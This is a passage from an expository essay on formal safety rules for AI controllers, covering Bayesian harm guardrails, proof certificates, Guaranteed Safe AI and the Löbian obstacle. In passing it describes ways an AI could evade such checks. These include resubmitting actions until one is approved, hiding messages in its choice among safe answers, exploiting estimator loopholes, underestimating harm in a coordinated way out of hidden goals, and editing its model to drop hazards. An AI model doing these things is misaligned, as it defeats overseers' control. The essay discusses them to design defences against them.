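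A "Yes" from a reliable procedure is evidence for φ, but the resulting probability of φ also depends on how probable φ was beforehand. Suppose a controller uses a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable procedure to check 10,000 proposed actions, of which only 100 are safe. It will approve nearly all of the safe actions and about 10 of the 9,900 unsafe ones, so about 9% of the actions it approves will be unsafe. Halpern and Pucella make the general point that, with this procedure, a "Yes" makes φ at least 90% probable only if φ was at least 1% probable beforehand. For a "Yes" to make φ at least 99% probable, φ must have been at least about 9% probable beforehand.

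A program may also be able to get an unsafe action approved by submitting it repeatedly. If it submits the same action 1,000 times and the procedure makes fresh random choices each time, the chance of at least one "Yes" can be as high as 63%. The controller should therefore record each refusal and not let another program get a different answer by asking again.

A procedure that is (½, 0)-reliable for "this action is safe" misses up to half of the safe actions but never approves an unsafe one. Although the procedure is random, an agent can use its "Yes" answers under the known-safe rule as it would those of a sound procedure.

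A safety margin can sometimes prevent a procedure's dangerous mistakes. Halpern and Pucella describe a robot whose sensor gives the correct distance to a wall half the time, and is otherwise one unit too high or too low. Suppose the robot may move only if the wall is more than 10 units away. If it moves on a reading of 11, the wall may be exactly 10 units away. If it waits for a reading of 12, the wall is at least 11 units away, because the error is never more than one unit. If the sensor had a small chance of an error of any size, no margin would make it certain that the wall was more than 10 units away.

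Random guessing also affects rules about what other agents can find out. An eavesdropper who lacks a key may guess it, so a rule that she must never be able to read a message is too strict. A realistic rule would limit her chance of reading a message that she could not have read without guessing. Halpern and Pucella's bound puts this chance below 2% if the intercepted messages use 10 of a billion possible keys and she tries a million keys at random.

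### Rejecting actions that are too likely to do harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails, which are programs that reject an action proposed by an AI system if the action's estimated probability of harm is too high. Because the true theory of how the world works is unknown, the guardrail gives each of many theories a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data come in.

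Averaging the theories' predictions can hide a danger that only an unlikely theory predicts. Suppose a guardrail for the valve has three theories left.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm if the valve opens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.08 | 5% |
| C | 0.02 | 90% |

The average is about 2.3%, so a guardrail with a limit of 3% lets the controller open the valve. If theory C is true, harm is then 90% likely.

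Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight so far, including its own. With α = 0.05, it keeps A and B, so its estimate is 5%. With α = 0.01, it also keeps C, and its estimate is 90%. It rejects the action in both cases.

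They prove that this estimate is unlikely ever to be too low if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, where δ is the chance of failure that the engineers will accept.

1. The data come from the true theory, so the reciprocal of its weight does not rise on average.
2. It follows that the weight has at most a probability of δ of ever falling below δ times its starting value.
3. If it never does, it always stays above α, so the guardrail always keeps the true theory.
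4. The guardrail uses the highest estimate among the theories it keeps, so its estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

Unlike the guarantees for logical induction, this one applies from the start. But to choose α, engineers need a lower limit on the starting weight of the true theory, and they don't know which theory that is. If they choose a very small α to be safe, the guardrail keeps many far-fetched theories and rejects almost every action. A simpler guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove that its estimate is eventually high enough, but they do not say how much data this takes.

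They tested the guardrails in a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. The game has 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at the start, and it "explodes" if a reward is too high. The theorem gives a 90% guarantee only if α is below about 0.0001. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. The agent often died when α was close to 1 and the guardrail rejected few actions.

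Even a guardrail given the true pattern allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% chance of explosion per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions would be about 93%. A guardrail with accurate probabilities therefore still needs a limit on the total risk across the whole series of actions.

### Which steps assume an ideal reasoner

The proof takes for granted that the guardrail can carry out every calculation.

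| What the guardrail has to do | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Give each theory a starting weight | The true theory is among them, with a weight above zero |
| Update the weights | The guardrail calculates exactly how probable each theory makes the data |
| Find each theory's probability of harm | The guardrail works out everything the theory implies about the action |
| Find the most pessimistic plausible theory | The search misses no theory that it should keep |

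The first assumption concerns the choice of theories, and the other three require ideal Bayesian inference. The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include how to estimate the weights, search for the pessimistic theory, correct the errors of a learned estimator, and stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

The third assumption is again logical omniscience. A theory may imply that the pressure is high, but a guardrail that does not make the necessary case split can still estimate the risk at 0.5%. Under the rule "Reject the action if its estimated probability of harm is above 1%", the controller then opens the valve. This wording has the same weakness as the no-known-danger rule.

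The rule also needs to cover cases in which the estimator gives no answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a guardrail of this kind for AI agents, considers one such case. If a question's premise has a probability of zero, the probability of harm given that premise is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The guardrail can reject questions whose premises are too improbable. A guardrail that only rejected estimates above a limit would let through questions that have no estimate.

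Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the proposal further and relax part of the idealisation. Their Predictor is a trained program that approximates the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign on the same data. Without assuming that it recognises everything the data imply, they prove that with enough computation it will rarely be confident where the ideal reasoner is not. For example, it will rarely put the probability of harm below 1% when the ideal reasoner puts it above 2%.

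The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs, namely that the Predictor's answers converge to the ideal ones on the questions it will face in use. As with logical induction, the guarantee holds only in the limit, so after any finite amount of training the Predictor may be confidently wrong about unusual questions.

Bengio and colleagues recommend a margin for the remaining error, like the robot's margin for sensor error. If the estimates were never off by more than half a percentage point, a guardrail could ensure that the ideal figure was below 1% by accepting only estimates below 0.5%. If they could be off by a full point, no estimate would be low enough. But they leave measuring the error from limited computation to future work, so nobody knows how wide the margin should be. Even the ideal figure may be wrong if the data contain too little information about a hazard.

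The paper's main safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions, as one with hidden goals would. It shows that the probability of this is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before any training, among those that fit the training target equally well. The second is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one in a million were dangerous and training could increase the share 100-fold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them.

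A missed deduction is an honest mistake rather than a coordinated one, and the theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. In its announcement of the paper, LawZero, the organisation behind the design, makes the same point about one-off honest mistakes.

For some rules, no guardrail can block every forbidden output and allow every other one, even with unlimited computing power. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, such a guardrail is possible only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Where no such algorithm exists, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

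A rule based on probabilities should therefore treat a missing estimate as a reason to refuse, and should limit the total risk:

> Take the action only if you have estimated its probability of harm, and the estimate plus its error margin fits within what is left of this year's risk budget. Otherwise, take the fallback.

Engineers should set aside part of the risk budget for the fallback, which can also fail. They also need evidence for the error margin. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that an action's risk is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 independent trials without harm. Few plants could run that many, so engineers usually have to calculate such a small risk using a model of the plant. An inspector should then check whether the calculations cover every case, since an overlooked case could carry far more risk than the margin allows.

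## Acting only on a checked proof of safety

An inspector who could never have produced a safety calculation may still be able to check it line by line. A rule can exploit this by letting an agent act only if it holds a certificate, a written proof of safety that a simple program can check:

> doesᵢ(a) → agent i holds a certificate that its checker accepts as a proof of safe(a)

The proof can come from an engineer, a faster computer or even an untrusted program, so the agent doesn't have to find it. If the checker is sound and the proof's premises are true, the rule never permits a harmful action. An agent without a checked proof has to refuse, even if its information implies that the action is safe.

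### A certificate for the two pumps

The controller that could use only modus ponens left the valve shut because it could not reason by cases. An engineer can do that reasoning for it and hand over this certificate, where p and q again stand for "pump 1 is running" and "pump 2 is running", and s for "the pressure is low":

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ∨ q | Shared meter |
| 2 | p → s | Plant manual |
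| 3 | q → s | Plant manual |
| 4 | (p → s) → ((q → s) → ((p ∨ q) → s)) | Logical axiom |
| 5 | (q → s) → ((p ∨ q) → s) | Modus ponens, lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | (p ∨ q) → s | Modus ponens, lines 3 and 5 |
| 7 | s | Modus ponens, lines 1 and 6 |

Line 4 contains the case split. The controller had no logical axioms before, so the engineer also has to give it a short list of axiom patterns. The controller then checks that the last line is the statement it needs and that every line is a current reading, a manual entry, an instance of a listed pattern, or the result of modus ponens on two earlier lines. If the meter reading has expired, the controller rejects line 1 and leaves the valve shut.

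A certificate can be checked quickly relative to its length, but it may be very long. The table of eight possible worlds is also a proof that the pressure is low, but such tables soon become too long to use. Unless NP = coNP, no proof system has a short certificate for every conclusion that follows from an agent's information. The certificate rule is therefore practical only when someone can find a reasonably short proof.

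### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists developed certificates of this kind for running programs from untrusted sources. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a method in which the computer that will run the program first publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. For example, the policy may allow a program to read memory only at certain addresses. The program's supplier proves that the program obeys the policy and sends the proof with the code. The receiving computer checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times without checking each operation.

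A valid proof is useless if it is about a different program, so the receiver works out for itself what the supplier must prove. It uses the program's instructions to compute a logical formula, called a verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. It accepts only a proof of that formula. Tampering with the code or the proof usually causes the check to fail. If the check succeeds anyway, the program still obeys the policy.

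Necula's main example is a short, handwritten machine-level program that adds up the numbers in a list. The loop is the hard part of the proof because nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. The supplier has to state a condition that holds at the start of every pass, here that one part of memory holds a list and another holds a whole number. The proof then shows that each pass preserves this condition.

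The certificate proves only that the program meets the policy. In this example the policy requires the result to be a whole number, so a program that always returned zero would pass too. The receiver still has to trust the checker and the policy, which may leave out a hazard such as corrosion.

Skipping the checks during operation saves a lot of time. In an earlier experiment, Necula and Lee used the method for packet filters, small programs inside an operating system that select the network messages an application wants. These filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in a standard system that checked each memory access as it happened. Necula and Lee found that generating the proofs was the main practical difficulty. When part of a proof is too hard, the supplier can add a check to the program, such as a test that an address is within bounds, so that there is less to prove.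 A valve controller's designer could similarly add a pressure switch when a proof about the pumps is too hard.

### Reasons in place of knowledge

Standard epistemic logic can express that the controller knows the pressure is low, but not how it knows. Justification logic, which Sergei Artemov began developing in the 1990s, replaces "A is known" with t:A, meaning "t is a reason for A". Its central principle is

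> u:(A → B) → (t:A → (u·t):B)

If u is a reason for "if A then B" and t is a reason for A, then the two combined, written u·t, are a reason for B. Let m be the meter reading, a and b the two entries in the manual, and c the logical axiom. The certificate for the two pumps then becomes

> (((c·a)·b)·m):s

The principle resembles closure under implication, but here each inference makes the reason longer. If a conclusion takes a million inferences, its reason must record them all, whereas the formula Ks has the same length however hard s is to derive.

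Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, use this difference to test whether a logic assumes logical omniscience. They compare the length of a proof with the length of the statement that somebody knows its conclusion. They do not forbid particular inferences, because any long proof consists of simple ones.

Suppose a logic has a fast method for checking proofs. Let A be any valid statement in that logic asserting that F is known, and let |A| be its length.

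- The logic passes the weak test if there is a polynomial P such that, for every such A, F has a proof of size at most P(|A|).
- The logic passes the strong test if there is a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that constructs a proof of F from any such A.

Standard epistemic logics fail both tests if, as is widely believed, NP ≠ coNP and P ≠ NP. In these logics KF is valid whenever F is, and KF is only one symbol longer than F. If such a logic passed the weak test, every tautology would have a proof of polynomial length, so NP would equal coNP. If it passed the strong test, P would equal NP. Ho Ngoc Duc's logic, in which an agent knows things "after some reasoning", has the same problem, because that phrase adds a fixed number of symbols however much reasoning the agent needs.

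Artemov and Kuznets then add information to the statement of knowledge until it passes.

| What the statement records | Result |
|---|---|
| Only that F is known | Fails both tests, unless NP = coNP |
| The number of inferences | Passes the weak test if the size of a proof is its number of lines |
| How the inferences fit together | Passes the weak test even if the size of a proof is its number of symbols |
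| How they fit together and which axioms they use | Passes the strong test |

In the second row, the statement "known in a million steps" must count as roughly a million symbols long, although the number has only seven digits. The last row is a form of justification logic.

Artemov and Kuznets note that stating Fermat's Last Theorem did not help anyone know that it was true. By contrast, the program Coq produced a proof of the Four Colour Theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) that is detailed enough for another computer to check, though a person probably could not.

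Their tests cover statements that an agent can prove outright, and they leave conclusions from particular readings to future work. An engineer can work around this limit by putting the readings into the statement, as in "if the shared meter shows power and the manual is correct, the pressure is low". The tests also suggest that a controller should log its full reason for an action, so that an inspector can reconstruct the proof quickly. With only "opening the valve was safe" in the log, the inspector may face a long search for the proof.

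### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying the certificate rule to powerful AI systems. They want three components between an AI system and the world:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of each output.
- A safety specification describes which results are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence that anyone can audit, ideally a proof, that the AI system or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

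For the valve, the world model would cover the pumps and the pressure, the specification would be "the valve never opens at high pressure", and the verifier would supply certificates like the one above. Nobody would need to understand how the AI system chose its action. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking a proof to confirming that it is a needle, which is much easier. A proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect the checker even if they can't follow the proof.

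The verifier may prove that harm is impossible, that the probability of harm is below some limit, or only that its estimate of that probability would become correct with unlimited computation. This last guarantee is much weaker, like the long-run guarantees of logical induction.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that aircraft controllers already use world models that engineers wrote by hand. For more complicated settings, they suggest that AI systems could write the model and experts could audit it. People may be the hardest part to model. One option is to list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and require the proof to cover all of it. A car would then need a proof that it is safe whichever way a pedestrian turns.

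### Proofs about a model

The main objection is that a proof about a model may not hold in the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had verified that its software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather its supporters spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

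Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies, one of which is that the guarantee can account for the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an action that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens as n grows, and the proof cannot supply ε, so engineers have to estimate it by other means.

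They also reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the system's own model might be one that no person can audit, and an unreliable system can also do a great deal of harm. Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and gives reviewers something definite to criticise, but it does not make the assumptions more likely to be correct.

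*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, adds that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Such a model includes every possibility that might be real, along with many that are not. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for example, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of the known-safe rule.

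The same reply recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup when observations depart from the model, as a shield should. It also recommends making each proof valid for only a short period, after which the system stops unless it has a new one. These measures help with errors that are noticed early enough to act on, but do little in the case of the corroded valve.

Dickson also asks how anyone can tell that a given machine is the one the proof describes. The reply is to combine the certificate with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. A very capable AI system could also hide a message or a side effect in its choice among several safe answers. If there is also a proof that only one answer meets the requirements, the system can only give that answer or decline, which leaves almost no room to hide anything. Few practical problems have a single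 acceptable answer, but engineers can still limit how many the system may choose from.

The reply concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what makes a conversation safe, and for systems with chaotic dynamics. It suits power grids, supply chains and verified software much better. These limits make the proposal a plan for particular systems rather than a general solution, which somewhat weakens Dickson's objection.

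Finding proofs has become much easier since then. When the reply appeared, AI systems' success rate on one benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By late 2026, AI systems were producing Lean-checkable proofs of major new results, including the two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, and argued that the harder problems were writing the model and the specification.

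Work on world models supports that view. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe to use. Errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions, and these errors can persist when the model updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn both a predictive model and a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier research in which the error from simplifying could be measured. Measuring this error could help engineers estimate ε, but only for situations like those in the data.

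### Löb's theorem

So far, the agent has checked one certificate at a time. Approving certificates it has not seen is harder, and it may have to do this before handing over to a newer controller that will find its own proofs. The agent then needs to know that whatever the newer controller proves safe really is safe. If both use the same proof system, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits the agent's ability to prove this.

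Let T be a formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". T can express □φ as a statement about numbers, because formulas and proofs can be encoded as numbers. Löb's theorem is:

> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. The proof of this result uses Kurt Gödel's methods to construct a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

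| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 2 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Construction of ψ |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | A proof of ψ can be extended, using step 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Step 3 and modus ponens inside T |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | T can check any proof of ψ |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Steps 1 and 6 |
| 8 | ψ | Steps 2 and 7 |
| 9 | □ψ | T can check the proof of ψ in steps 1 to 8 |
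| 10 | φ | Steps 7 and 9 |

Suppose that T could prove □safe(a) → safe(a) for every action a. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including opening the valve at high pressure. If T also proves that some action is unsafe, it is inconsistent. So a consistent system that can prove some action unsafe cannot prove, for every action, that if it proves the action safe, the action is safe.

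Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that this blocks the most straightforward design for an agent that builds its successors. They call the problem the Löbian obstacle. For the valve, it arises as follows:

1. The old controller may do something only if T proves it safe, and this includes handing over to the new controller.
2. The new controller will follow the same rule, so it will take an action b only if T proves safe(b).
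3. To approve the handover, the old controller has to prove in T that b will be safe.
4. It doesn't know which actions the new controller will choose, so it needs □safe(b) → safe(b) for every b that might come up.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

The old controller would have to prove every possible action safe in advance, which would leave little reason to hand over control. The same problem arises if it has to approve its own future decisions. More computing time does not help, because the theorem concerns whether a proof exists, not how long it takes to find. Checking a particular proof of safe(b) avoids the problem, because the controller can follow the proof and derive safe(b) itself without assuming that T is always right.

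### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is for each controller to use a slightly weaker system than the one before. Given a base system T₀, T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A controller that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because it can prove that T₉'s conclusions are true. That successor can approve one that uses T₈.

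The chain ends after ten handovers because a controller that uses T₀ cannot approve another like itself. If a controller needs such approval for its own decisions each day, ten levels last only ten days. Whoever installs the first controller must also accept all the added assumptions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but acknowledge that these only partly address the underlying puzzles.

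Limiting the length of proofs does not fully remove the obstacle. For any given action and limit, T can prove that a proof within the limit would be correct, if necessary by checking every text of that length. But this can take exponential time, and it means doing the successor's work beforehand. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so reasoners with limited time also face a form of the obstacle.

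Critch uses the theorem to get programs to cooperate. Suppose two controllers can read each other's code, and each opens its valve if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the other will open its valve. If there is a proof within the limit that both valves will open, both controllers find it and open them. This conditional can be proved from the controllers' code, so by Critch's theorem, if the limit is high enough, there is a proof that both valves will open, and both controllers open them. The same reasoning lets programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

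This is useful for coordination, but the proof shows only that the valves will open, not that opening them is safe. The approach also gives up the general principle that whatever is provable is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) describes Critch's agent as working with mathematical knowledge, unlike a person dealing with the external world.

Ahrenbach instead changes the logic of knowledge and belief. The proof of Löb's theorem needs four things: self-referential sentences, closure under implication, necessitation (the rule that an agent knows or believes whatever the logic proves), and positive introspection, which is used in step 5. The standard logics of knowledge and belief have the last three, and adding self-reference to them leads to contradictions. For example, a logic in which agents never believe contradictions would prove that they believe one.

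Ahrenbach keeps self-reference, closure and necessitation, and drops positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. An agent can then know that an action is safe without knowing that it knows this, so it could comply with the known-safe rule without being able to confirm that it was.

Dropping positive introspection also means giving up Bφ → BKφ, the principle that whoever believes something believes that they know it. Ahrenbach now calls this "Overconfident Belief", but it was an axiom of the earlier pilot logic. One of the new logics replaces it with a weaker principle, that an agent who believes φ does not believe that they don't know φ:

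> Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ

This change preserves the main result about pilots. The proof used the old axiom only to show that a pilot who believes an action's precondition does not believe that he lacks knowledge of that precondition, and the new principle gives that directly. The result still depends on deductive closure.

However, the new logics do not fully avoid the problem of self-reference. Both keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Let g be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know g".

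1. If the agent knew g, g would be true, and so the agent would not know g.
2. The agent therefore does not know g.
3. This is equivalent to g, so the logic has proved g.
4. By necessitation, the agent knows g, which contradicts step 2.

Philosophers call this the knower paradox. It does not use positive introspection, so dropping that principle cannot prevent it. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem fails in certain possible-worlds models, but no model of these logics can contain a sentence like g. To allow such sentences, a logic would also have to restrict necessitation or give up the principle that knowledge is true. Ahrenbach sets aside the second option because it would break with the whole history of Western thinking about knowledge.

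An agent can also use probability instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results on that basis. In that paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. The paper's agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

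In the simplest version, the agent starts by choosing one plan that covers every situation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, as long as results depend only on outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never has to trust a later decision that it could not predict. In a second version, the agent decides each case separately. The proof then depends on the assumption that these separate choices never work against one another, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

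Even without such assumptions, results of this kind would not be enough for a safety rule, because an agent that does harm may prefer to stay as it is. Logical inductors can also learn to trust their own later probabilities, but only in the long run.

### Keeping the checker outside the agent

For a practical rule, the simplest way round the obstacle is to avoid asking the agent for general trust in future proofs. Every controller, old or new, can submit its certificates to the same small checker, and engineers can decide whether to rely on that checker. They too are assuming something that the checker's own system cannot prove, but they can test the checker, read its few hundred lines and compare its answers with those of a second one. The rule for the valve could read:

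> Open the valve only if the checker has accepted a certificate for this opening, based on the current model and hazard list and on unexpired readings. If it has not accepted one by the deadline, take the fallback action. Do not change the checker, the model or the hazard list.

If the controller could edit the model, removing a hazard from it might be easier than proving that the valve is safe. Engineers should therefore protect all three with hardware that the controller cannot write to. They should also test the checker with certificates that contain deliberate errors, such as an expired reading, a missing case or a valid proof about a different valve.
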